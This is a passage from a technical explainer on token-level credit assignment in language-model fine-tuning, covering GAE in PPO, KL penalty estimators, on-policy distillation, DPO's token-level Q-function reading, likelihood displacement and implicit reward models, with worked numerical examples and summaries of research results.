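δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After the last token, the next prediction counts as zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from the token to the end of the response, with weights that shrink with distance:

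Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often set to 0.95. PPO weights token t by Âₜ times the importance ratio, with the same kind of clipping as in GRPO.

With γ = 1 and no KL penalty, a perfect critic's prediction error at each token is the change in V from one prefix to the next, which is the token's true advantage. In the miniature example, these advantages are +0.3 for A and, after A, +0.2 for c and −0.8 for d.

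With λ = 0, each token's weight is its own prediction error, so a perfect critic recovers the true advantage in every single response. Larger values of λ mix in the errors of later tokens:

| Token and response | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | Broadcast weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in "A c" | +0.3 | +0.49 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A in "A d" | +0.3 | −0.46 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| c in "A c" | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
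| d in "A d" | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

At λ = 0.95, the update lowers the probability of A when d follows, much as GRPO's does. But with a perfect critic, the later errors average to zero over the possible continuations, so the average weight on A is still correct, at 0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.46 = +0.3.

At λ = 1, all the predictions between token t and the end cancel, which leaves the return-to-go minus V(sₜ). This weight consists of the true advantage and the luck term from the previous section. The prefix term is gone because V(sₜ) already accounts for the earlier tokens. PPO at λ = 1 therefore improves on a broadcast advantage by using a baseline for each prefix, but it does not remove the luck that comes after the token.

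Many implementations then shift and scale the advantages in a batch to mean 0 and variance 1. The shift gives a small nonzero weight to a filler token whose advantage was exactly zero. As with any constant baseline, the effect of this weight mostly cancels over many samples.

### When credit depends on the critic

At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, a prediction error at the end of a response reaches a token 100 positions earlier at 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of its size. In a response of 24 tokens, it reaches the first token at 31 percent. The same λ can therefore cut off nearly all direct credit to early tokens in a long solution while limiting it far less in a short continuation.

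Whether this does any harm depends on how soon the critic's prediction reflects a token's effect. Suppose a model makes a sign error at position 50 of a 950-token solution, and this lowers its chance of success from 0.8 to 0. A perfect critic's prediction drops immediately, so the wrong token gets an advantage of −0.8. If the prediction drops 20 tokens later, the wrong token gets 0.95²⁰ × −0.8, or about −0.29. If the prediction stays at 0.8 until the grader rejects the answer, the prediction error comes 900 tokens too late, and almost none of it reaches position 50. At λ = 1, the wrong token gets −0.8 in all three cases, but with the third critic, so does every other token.

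A short calculation shows how much the critic's mistakes matter in general. Let e(s) be the critic's prediction at prefix s minus the true V(s). With γ = 1, the average of Âₜ over the possible continuations is the true advantage plus

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [e(sₜ₊₁) + λ e(sₜ₊₂) + λ² e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

with each later error averaged over the continuations. The error at the current prefix drops out of the average gradient like any baseline. The errors at later prefixes depend on yₜ and do not drop out. At λ = 0.95, their average distance from the token is about 20 positions, provided the response is long. PPO then credits a token largely by how the critic rates the next few dozen tokens. At λ = 1, the factor 1 − λ is zero, and even a terrible critic adds only noise.

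For instance, if the critic in the miniature predicts 0.5 everywhere, its error after A is −0.3. At λ = 0, the average weight on A is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the model never learns to prefer A. The average weight is 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.285 at λ = 0.95, and 0.3 at λ = 1. With a hundred tokens between A and the reward instead of one, the average weight at λ = 0.95 would fall to about 0.002.

The same decay slows the critic's learning, because its targets contain Âₜ. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere and the final reward is 1, the target 100 positions before the end is 0.006. In later rounds, the reward can influence earlier targets more, since the predictions near the end improve first and are then used in the targets for earlier prefixes. VC-PPO, a 2025 variant, avoids this delay by using λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the policy. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model from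 the same year, used λ = 1 for both.

PPO's training signal for a token can therefore reflect rewards up to the end of the response at any λ, but when λ is below 1, most of the information about distant rewards comes through the value head's estimate. Lowering λ reduces the noise from actual outcomes but makes the signal more sensitive to errors in that estimate.

### What a discount would add

Lowering the discount γ to 0.99 has a different effect from slightly lowering λ. GAE multiplies the two, but γ also changes what the critic learns to predict. In the miniature with γ = 0.9, writing A leads to an expected reward of 0.8 one step later, which is discounted to 0.72. The discounted value for B is 0.18, and the value at the start is 0.45. A perfect critic therefore gives A an advantage of +0.27, compared with +0.3 without discounting.

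A good enough critic can therefore restore the distant credit that λ cuts off, but not what γ removes, because discounting reduces the value of distant rewards in the objective itself. If the final score is negative, as with the −1 for a missing full stop, a discount would favour postponing it. Each token's credit would also include less of the KL penalties from later in the response.

### Penalties from later tokens

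Suppose the goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model over whole responses. That divergence is the average of u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive its gradient in the same way as the policy gradient. The log-ratios take the place of rewards, past log-ratios drop out, and what remains is

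E[ Σₜ (uₜ + uₜ₊₁ + … + u_T) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

They then split this into one part with only uₜ and another with the log-ratios of later tokens. A penalty in the reward includes both parts, while a penalty in the loss, which the trainer computes separately at each position, includes at most the uₜ part.

The response with log-ratios 0.1, 0.0 and 2.0 shows the difference. The last token is about 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the earlier two are almost unchanged. Before multiplying by β, each token's share of the penalty is:

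| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The middle column assumes λ = 1 and leaves out the critic's baseline. At λ = 0.95 with a critic that predicts 0, the first token's penalty would be 0.1 + 0.95² × 2.0 = 1.9. Over longer distances, PPO can count later penalties only if its critic predicts them.

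The two placements can therefore train different choices. Suppose the reference model writes c and d equally often after A, the policy writes c with probability 0.8, and the two models agree everywhere else. The divergence after A is then 0.193. With the penalty in the reward and β = 1, the value after A falls from 0.8 to 0.607, and A's advantage falls from +0.3 to about +0.2. Training still raises the probability of A, but less strongly, because the policy departs from the reference after A. With the penalty in the loss, the divergence after A pulls the probability of c back towards 0.5 but does not lower A's advantage.

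### What each estimator does in the loss

The exact divergence at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so trainers usually estimate it from the sampled token. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described three estimators in a blog post. With u for the token's log-ratio, they are

k1 = u

k2 = u²/2

k3 = e^(−u) − 1 + u

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. k3 has the same average, because e^(−u) is π_ref/π, whose average under π is 1. k3 is also never negative and is usually less noisy than k1. k2 has a slightly different average.

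An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the weights alters both the log-ratio of each token and the frequency with which the model samples it. Automatic differentiation, applied to an estimator in the loss, follows only the change in the log-ratio. The reference model is fixed, so ∇u = ∇ log π, and the three gradients are:

- k1: ∇ log π, which averages to zero. This penalty does not restrain the policy at all, and only adds noise.
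- k2: u · ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) at that position. This is the right gradient for a penalty on the token's own divergence.
- k3: (1 − e^(−u)) · ∇ log π. Since π · e^(−u) = π_ref, this averages to −Σ π_ref · ∇ log π, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

KL(π‖π_ref) is called the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty follows the gradient of the forward KL at each position, which trains the policy to predict the reference model's next token. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not the gradient of the forward KL over whole responses either, because the prefixes still come from the policy.

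Each estimator multiplies a token's ∇ log π by a number. In the table, a positive number lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

| Log-ratio u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| −2.0 | 1 | −2.0 | −6.4 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k2 and k3 are nearly the same. Further away, the k3 gradient that lowers the probability of a token the policy favours too much never exceeds 1, while the gradient that raises the probability of a token it favours too little grows exponentially.

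In the example above, the policy gives c a probability of 0.8 after A, and the reference model gives it 0.5. The true gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the policy's probability is 1.39. When the estimators are used in the loss, their average gradients are 0 for k1, 1.39 for k2 and 1.88 for k3.

When the KL estimate is part of the reward, the trainer treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇ log π. This captures the change in sampling frequency but not the change in the estimate. For k1, the resulting gradient is exact on average because the missing part averages to zero. For k3, the result is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. In the example, that is 1.39 − 1.88 = −0.49, which has the opposite sign to the reverse KL gradient, so the penalty pushes the probability of c further above 0.5.

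### Do these differences matter in training?

The estimators with the worst gradients also do badly in practice. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with RLOO, the leave-one-out method, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some settings for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Qwen's stable runs gave results similar to training without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

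Tang and Munos found k1 in the loss just as useless. In a small test with 100 possible outputs, the policy still drifted away from the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, k1 produced the most divergence for a given reward. In the same training, k3 in the loss did about as well as the correct reverse-KL gradient at β = 0.001. They suspect that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly the same, which fits the first row of the table above.

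The direction of the KL matters more when the policy moves far from the reference. With a reward r, the best policy under the reverse KL is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Under the forward KL it is βπ_ref/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. If two outputs start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, then at β = 0.1 the worse one ends up with a probability of about 0.005 percent under the reverse KL and about 5 percent under the forward KL. Putting k3 in the loss therefore preserves alternatives that the stated objective would nearly eliminate, which Tang and Munos regard as a bug.

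Their clearest evidence on later tokens comes from distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to match a larger one, the teacher. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student to minimize its KL divergence from a 70-billion-parameter teacher on responses the student wrote. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct gradient for each token's own divergence did better, and the full gradient, which includes later tokens, did better still. Reducing the noise of the full gradient sped up training further. These results directly support counting later tokens when the models start far apart, though the measure of success was the divergence, not performance on a task.

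Shah and colleagues found that after 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The average relative gains were 6 percent on two mathematics tests and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in the sciences. The researchers conclude that trainers should use an unbiased gradient by default.

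That comparison doesn't show that the longer horizon caused the gains, because k1 in the reward both follows the reverse KL and includes later penalties, whereas k3 in the loss does neither. Shah and colleagues didn't test k2 in the loss, which would have separated the two effects by following the reverse KL without the later penalties. They found that neither the policies' entropy nor their forward KL from the reference model explained the gap. Smaller values of β generally gave better results, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no KL penalty did best. But in asynchronous training, where the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy, both stable penalties prevented instability.

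*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends the opposite placement. It argues that with long reasoning and reliable rewards, a penalty that includes all later divergence does not help, even though it gives the correct gradient of the usual objective. In the main comparison, Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent on seven datasets. Replacing its fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's past weights raised this to 34.8 percent. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving average but puts the penalty on whole responses, averaged 10.6 percent.

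Zhang and Ba take this as confirmation that the penalty should apply to each token separately. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than where it puts the penalty, and those other differences could account for much of the gap. PPO, which usually puts the penalty in the reward, scored 30.3 percent in the same comparison, close to GRPO, so placement alone is less likely to explain WARP's result.

Noise is a more plausible reason to leave out later penalties. Suppose the log-ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each token. Their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so at β = 0.05 it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 to a token's weight. Over 10,000 tokens, that rises to 0.5, which equals the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward on a question the model gets right half the time. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their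 main experiments, so they may not have had this problem.

Zhang and Ba's largest gain came from reducing noise at each position. They computed the divergence exactly for the 32 most probable tokens and sampled only from the rest, instead of relying on one sampled token. This raised the average score from 34.8 to 42.3 percent with the forward KL, but only to 36.4 percent with the reverse KL. Adding a term that encourages variety raised the reverse KL's score to 42.5 percent. The forward direction that GRPO took from k3 therefore seems to have helped in this setting, perhaps because it keeps more alternatives available during training.

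Zhang and Ba also show a simple repair for the estimators. Multiplying k3 by the ratio of π to a frozen copy of π leaves k3's value unchanged, since the ratio equals 1. But the ratio's gradient is ∇ log π, which supplies the missing change in sampling frequency. The repaired k3 has the right average and the right reverse-KL gradient for the token's own position, but it still leaves out later tokens.

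### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation turns the per-token KL penalty into the entire training signal. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how probable each of the student's tokens was. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from 2025, each token's advantage is

Âₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | sₜ)

This is the negative of the log-ratio u, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The method uses no critic and no score for the final answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that switching to it can take a one-line change in code that already has a KL penalty.

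The method sets the discount to zero, so a token's weight doesn't depend on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab concedes in a side note that a discount above zero would be "more mathematically correct", but reports that it did not improve performance. The note gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how thoroughly the company tested this. The zero discount also lets the trainer use unfinished responses, because it can calculate each token's weight without knowing the outcome.

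The results suggest that such a short horizon can be enough to teach reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 prompts with written solutions, and it scored 60 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 percent. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4 percent with on-policy distillation and 67.6 percent with reinforcement learning, with distillation taking roughly a tenth of the computing time.

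A signal with a horizon of one token can still train a student to choose tokens according to later outcomes, because the teacher's probabilities may already reflect what tends to come later. If the student in the miniature writes A and B with equal probability and the teacher writes A with probability 0.9, A gets a weight of log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and B gets log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The student learns to prefer A, although neither c nor any reward entered these weights. If the teacher's preference came from reinforcement learning, the student acquires a preference that was trained by a signal with a much longer horizon.

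Thinking Machines Lab shows this on real text with a question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fall on tokens that begin phrases that misdirect its reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from what the student had already written. The teacher's probabilities therefore place the mistake near where the reasoning went wrong, whereas a grader that checks only the final answer would detect it only in that answer.

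With a discount of γ = 0, the credit a token gets doesn't depend on how well the student can follow the teacher afterwards. Suppose the teacher often opens with a method that it can carry out and the student cannot. With γ = 0, the student learns to copy the opening anyway. With γ = 1, the large divergence in the rest of the solution would count against the opening, and the student might learn to choose an easier method. This conflict disappears if the student can match the teacher exactly at every prefix, because the divergence is then zero at every token, whichever discount is used.

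This may help reconcile the side note with Tang and Munos, who found that counting later tokens sped up distillation. Their student started far from its teacher, and they measured divergence over whole responses. Thinking Machines Lab started with a student already trained on many worked solutions and measured its performance. When less divergence remains, later tokens have less to contribute but still add noise.

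The one-token signal may work less well on longer tasks. Fu, Huang and colleagues examine what changes when separate terms for each token replace the KL divergence over whole responses. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarizes their work, reports that the token-level method was surprisingly brittle in long-horizon tasks, even though it is meant to give the student feedback on the unfamiliar prefixes it reaches in them.

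## Derivation: DPO read as a token-level Q-function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) produces through training the kind of log-ratio between two models that on-policy distillation uses as its training signal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model, a critic or any sampling during training. Training adjusts the policy so that its log-ratios to the reference model agree with people's choices between pairs of finished responses. Within a response, every token gets the same weight, as in GRPO. Yet at the exact optimum, each token's log-ratio is an advantage that accounts for the rest of the response. Real training only approximates that optimum, and the evidence on how well DPO models assign credit is mixed.

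### One coefficient for each pair

Let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The implicit reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, which is a sum over its tokens:

r̂(y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ β · log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(m), with m = r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin m into a probability. The reference model never changes, so the update follows

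−∇L = β · σ(−m) · [Σ ∇ log π(y⁺ₜ | s⁺ₜ) − Σ ∇ log π(y⁻ₜ | s⁻ₜ)]

Every token of the preferred response therefore has weight β · σ(−m), and every token of the rejected response has weight −β · σ(−m). The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin m is initially 0 and the weights are ±0.05 at β = 0.1. When m reaches 2, the weights are ±0.012.

In the DPO gradient, the terms for tokens before the first difference between the two responses cancel. If "A c" beats "A d", the two copies of A get opposite weights at the same prefix, so the pair has no direct effect on the choice of A. After the responses diverge, the same word may appear in both, but its terms cancel only in part because the prefixes differ.

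Li, He and colleagues (2024) object in *2D-DPO* to treating all segments alike, so they multiply each token's log-ratio by a score that GPT-4o gave the sentence containing it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, scoring sentences for helpfulness raised the win rate over plain DPO from 29.4 to 29.8 percent for a Qwen model and from 25.9 to 26.7 percent for a Llama model. Scoring them for five qualities raised it to 30.3 and 27.0 percent. The benchmark's margin of error is about two points, so these gains are weak evidence that the uniform coefficient does much harm.

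As with GRPO, uniform weights can still give a sensible average. Suppose people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability p. Averaged over their choices, the update for this pair is

β · [p − σ(m)] · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)]

where m is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. The coefficient is a prediction error, the true preference rate minus the rate that the implicit rewards predict. If the pairs come from the starting policy itself, the first update averages to 2β times the REINFORCE gradient, with a response's chance of beating another random response as its reward. A then gets credit on average, even though single pairs may cancel or reverse it. The equivalence ends once the policy moves, and it never holds for responses that another model wrote.

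### From rewards to log-ratios

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO token by token. They start from the goal of the previous section, to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model over whole responses. The policy that does this best, π*, satisfies three equations:

Q*(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β · log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁)

V*(sₜ) = β · log Σ exp(Q*(sₜ, y)/β) (sum over all tokens y)

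π*(yₜ | sₜ) = exp([Q*(sₜ, yₜ) − V*(sₜ)]/β)

The first equation is the soft Bellman equation. It adds the token's reward, the reference model's term in the KL penalty, and the value V* of the resulting prefix to get the token's value, Q*. After the last token, V* is zero. The second equation is a soft maximum, which approaches the largest Q* as β shrinks. The third is a softmax, which a language model also uses to turn its raw output scores, the logits, into probabilities, so we can read the logits as Q*/β.

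Taking the logarithm of the third equation and inserting the first gives

β · log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

The right-hand side is an advantage. As with ordinary advantages, the values in the middle cancel when we add it up over a response, which leaves

Σₜ β · log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] = R − V*(start)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, assumes that people prefer y⁺ over y⁻ with probability σ(R⁺ − R⁻). Both responses answer the same prompt, so V*(start) cancels in the difference, leaving only log-ratios. Fitting these to the observed preferences gives exactly the DPO loss.

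V* is the expected reward minus the remaining KL penalties under the best policy, whereas PPO's critic estimates value under the current policy. DPO's target therefore stays fixed while the model changes.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions and their optimal Q-functions, Q*, correspond one-to-one. If two reward functions differ, there is a token where they differ and after which they agree. The values after that token are equal, so its Q-values must differ. This works because a growing text never returns to an earlier prefix. They conclude that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This holds even for a network with random weights, so it implies no foresight. Training has to make that reward one that people care about.

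Preferences between whole responses cannot determine the rewards of single tokens, either. In the miniature example, c earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Suppose instead that each token earned its ordinary advantage, such as +0.3 for A and +0.2 for c after A. Every response's total would fall by 0.5, so all preferences would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that each family of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β times a log-ratio, and DPO learns that one. DPO can therefore fit the preferences that any token-by-token reward produces, without revealing which token originally earned the reward.

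### The first token's log-ratio contains the future

Take the miniature with β = 1 and its policy as the reference model. The values are

V*(A) = log(0.8 · e¹ + 0.2 · e⁰) = 0.865

V*(B) = log(0.2 · e¹ + 0.8 · e⁰) = 0.295

V*(start) = log(0.5 · e^0.865 + 0.5 · e^0.295) = 0.620

and the log-ratios of the best policy follow from them:

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
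|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 1 | +0.245 | +0.135 | +0.380 |
| A d | 0 | +0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| B c | 1 | −0.325 | +0.705 | +0.380 |
| B d | 0 | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

The log-ratio of A is V*(A) − V*(start) = 0.865 − 0.620. The log-ratio of c after A is 1 − 0.865, and the two sum to 1 − 0.620. A has no immediate reward, so its entire log-ratio comes from what tends to follow it and would be zero with a horizon of one token.

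The best policy writes A with probability 0.5 · e^0.245 = 0.64, which is an outcome-sensitive choice. The numbers differ somewhat from the ordinary advantages of +0.3 and +0.2 because V* includes the policy's improvement at later tokens. As β grows, β times the log-ratio approaches the ordinary advantage.

### How comparisons of whole responses settle the credit

An update that weights all tokens equally can produce this uneven result because training stops only when the totals fit every comparison and the probabilities at each prefix must sum to one. The miniature has few enough responses to trace how this happens.

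Start with "A c" against "A d". A cancels, so the log-ratio u of c must exceed that of d by 1, the difference in reward. The new probabilities after A must also sum to one:

0.8 · eᵘ + 0.2 · eᵘ⁻¹ = 1

The only solution is u = 0.135. The same reasoning after B gives 0.705 for c. "A c" and "B c" earn the same reward, so people choose each half the time, and their total log-ratios must match. The log-ratio of A must therefore exceed that of B by 0.705 − 0.135 = 0.570. Since the probabilities of A and B also sum to one, this fixes their log-ratios at +0.245 and −0.325, even though no one compared A with B directly.

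This argument depends on three conditions:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward of a response as its strength.
2. The comparisons cover the possible responses and link them to one another.
3. Training reaches the exact minimum, and the network can represent it.

Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Suppose the only comparison in the miniature is "A c" against "B d", and people prefer "A c" 73 percent of the time, as a reward difference of 1 predicts. One solution puts all the credit on the first token by raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73 and leaving the second-token probabilities unchanged. Another puts all the credit on the second token by leaving the probabilities of A and B unchanged, raising c after A from 0.8 to 0.92, and lowering d after B from 0.8 to 0.34. Both have the same loss, so which one training reaches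 depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalizes.

Datasets also often contain a single judgment per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite optimum. When the responses come from another model, they may leave out the continuations that this policy would write. A token's log-ratio is then weak evidence of where that token would lead under this policy. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

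### Altered summaries, search and falling likelihoods

Rafailov and colleagues tested their reading on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one test, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed noticeably at both errors and barely changed on the other tokens. Two more altered summaries gave similar results.

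They call this a qualitative finding that needs a larger study, and it tests only part of the claim. The false salary contradicts the post as soon as it appears, so a log-ratio with no information about later tokens could have flagged it too. A test of foresight would need a token that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to a bad summary.

Their second test concerns search. Many systems search for good responses by scoring each partial response as the sum of its rewards so far and the estimated value of what remains. By the equations above, this score equals V*(start) plus β times the log-probability of the partial response under π*, so at the optimum, searching for the most probable text is already a search guided by future reward. The researchers tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. With five beams, win rates against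 the human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percent, as judged by GPT-4. More beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rates, which the researchers attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect learned reward. They tested only DPO models, so some of the gain may come from beam search itself.

The third result explains why preferred responses often become less probable during DPO. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward is

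E_ref[β · log (π/π_ref)] = −β · KL(π_ref‖π)

which is negative as soon as the policy moves. Trainers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble its typical output, and their average log-ratio has to fall. In the experiment, it fell after such fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It matters little if the lost probability goes to similar responses, but they show that it can go to responses with the opposite meaning.

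They produced it with one prompt and single-token responses, so there was no credit to divide among tokens. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, though mostly variants of "Yes" gained in its place. Models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete.

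The cause is how a model computes its logits. Each token has a vector, its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of this vector with the last hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (1, 2). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by 0, that of "Never" by −5 and that of "Yes" by +5. The logit of "Yes" rises because the subtraction mostly cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

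For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure the overlap with a score that they call CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected responses. In training runs on subsets of a preference dataset, displacement always increased with the subset's score. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict displacement.

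The researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refuse more unsafe requests by training it on pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the updates mainly separated one refusal from another, and compliance gained probability. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

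The exact solution doesn't have this problem, because comparisons with harmful responses would keep the probability of those responses low. Real preference pairs constrain only the difference between two responses and leave all other responses unconstrained. A negative log-ratio in a trained model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a token is bad. The token may belong to a preferred response that became less likely during training, but more slowly than the rejected one.

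### Words or meanings

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines how well implicit rewards carry over to new responses. It compares them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the hidden state at the end of a response. Both kinds of reward model started from the same language models and used the same data and loss.

In a controlled test, the models learned to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four phrasings of each. The explicit and implicit models both ranked these phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still made no mistakes, but the implicit ones were right about 2 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so training had reversed the ranking of most paraphrases.

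Razin and colleagues trace this to the update. If the hidden states stay fixed, the explicit reward of a new response changes according to how closely its hidden state resembles those of the training pair. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on a factor that is positive when the tokens match and may be negative when they differ. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from its alternatives, and the most likely alternative is often a synonym.

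With larger datasets, the picture is less one-sided. The table gives accuracy in ranking pairs of responses, averaged over six models:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
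| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row supports the defenders of implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues had already pointed to DPO models' strong results in ranking solutions to reasoning problems. The critics also reject one explanation for poor implicit rewards, that the model must learn to write good answers to recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3 percent of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, but could not produce a single correct cycle. An implicit reward only requires correct answers to become more probable than they were under the reference model, so they can still be extremely rare.

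These tests scored whole responses, so they give indirect evidence about single tokens. But they suggest that a high log-ratio on a token may reflect the words in the training pairs rather than the outcomes the token leads to.

### Reading step scores from the log-ratios

The score for each step of a solution is the sum, over the step's tokens, of β times the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) recommend this as a way to get a process reward model without labeling individual steps for training. They trained the scorer with DPO and with other losses, including one that needs only a correct-or-wrong label for each response.

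Their justification is an identity. For any prefix, the sum of implicit rewards so far is

q = β · log E_ref[exp(r̂(y)/β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of that prefix. In the miniature, q after A is log(0.8 · e^0.380 + 0.2 · e^(−0.620)) = 0.245, the log-ratio of A. Yuan and colleagues also show that q lies between the average and the maximum of r̂ over those continuations, and they argue that it may estimate a step's value better than either.

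The identity holds for any two language models, however trained. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's score for the finished response, but not that this score is correct. If the model gives a high implicit reward to a wrong solution, the scores of the steps leading to it will contain the same error. The bounds have the same limitation because they apply to r̂, not the true reward.

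In practice, the scores help to select solutions. Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Three language models, one of them the same Llama model, then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the scorer picked the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The DPO scorer reached an average accuracy of 50.4 percent, compared with 39.1 percent without selection. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling completions, reached 47.8 percent and used far more computation.

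Much of this gain did not require the new training, since selecting by the Llama model's log-probabilities beforehand already gave 45.8 percent. Picking the best of several solutions shows that a score can rank them, but not that it locates their errors.

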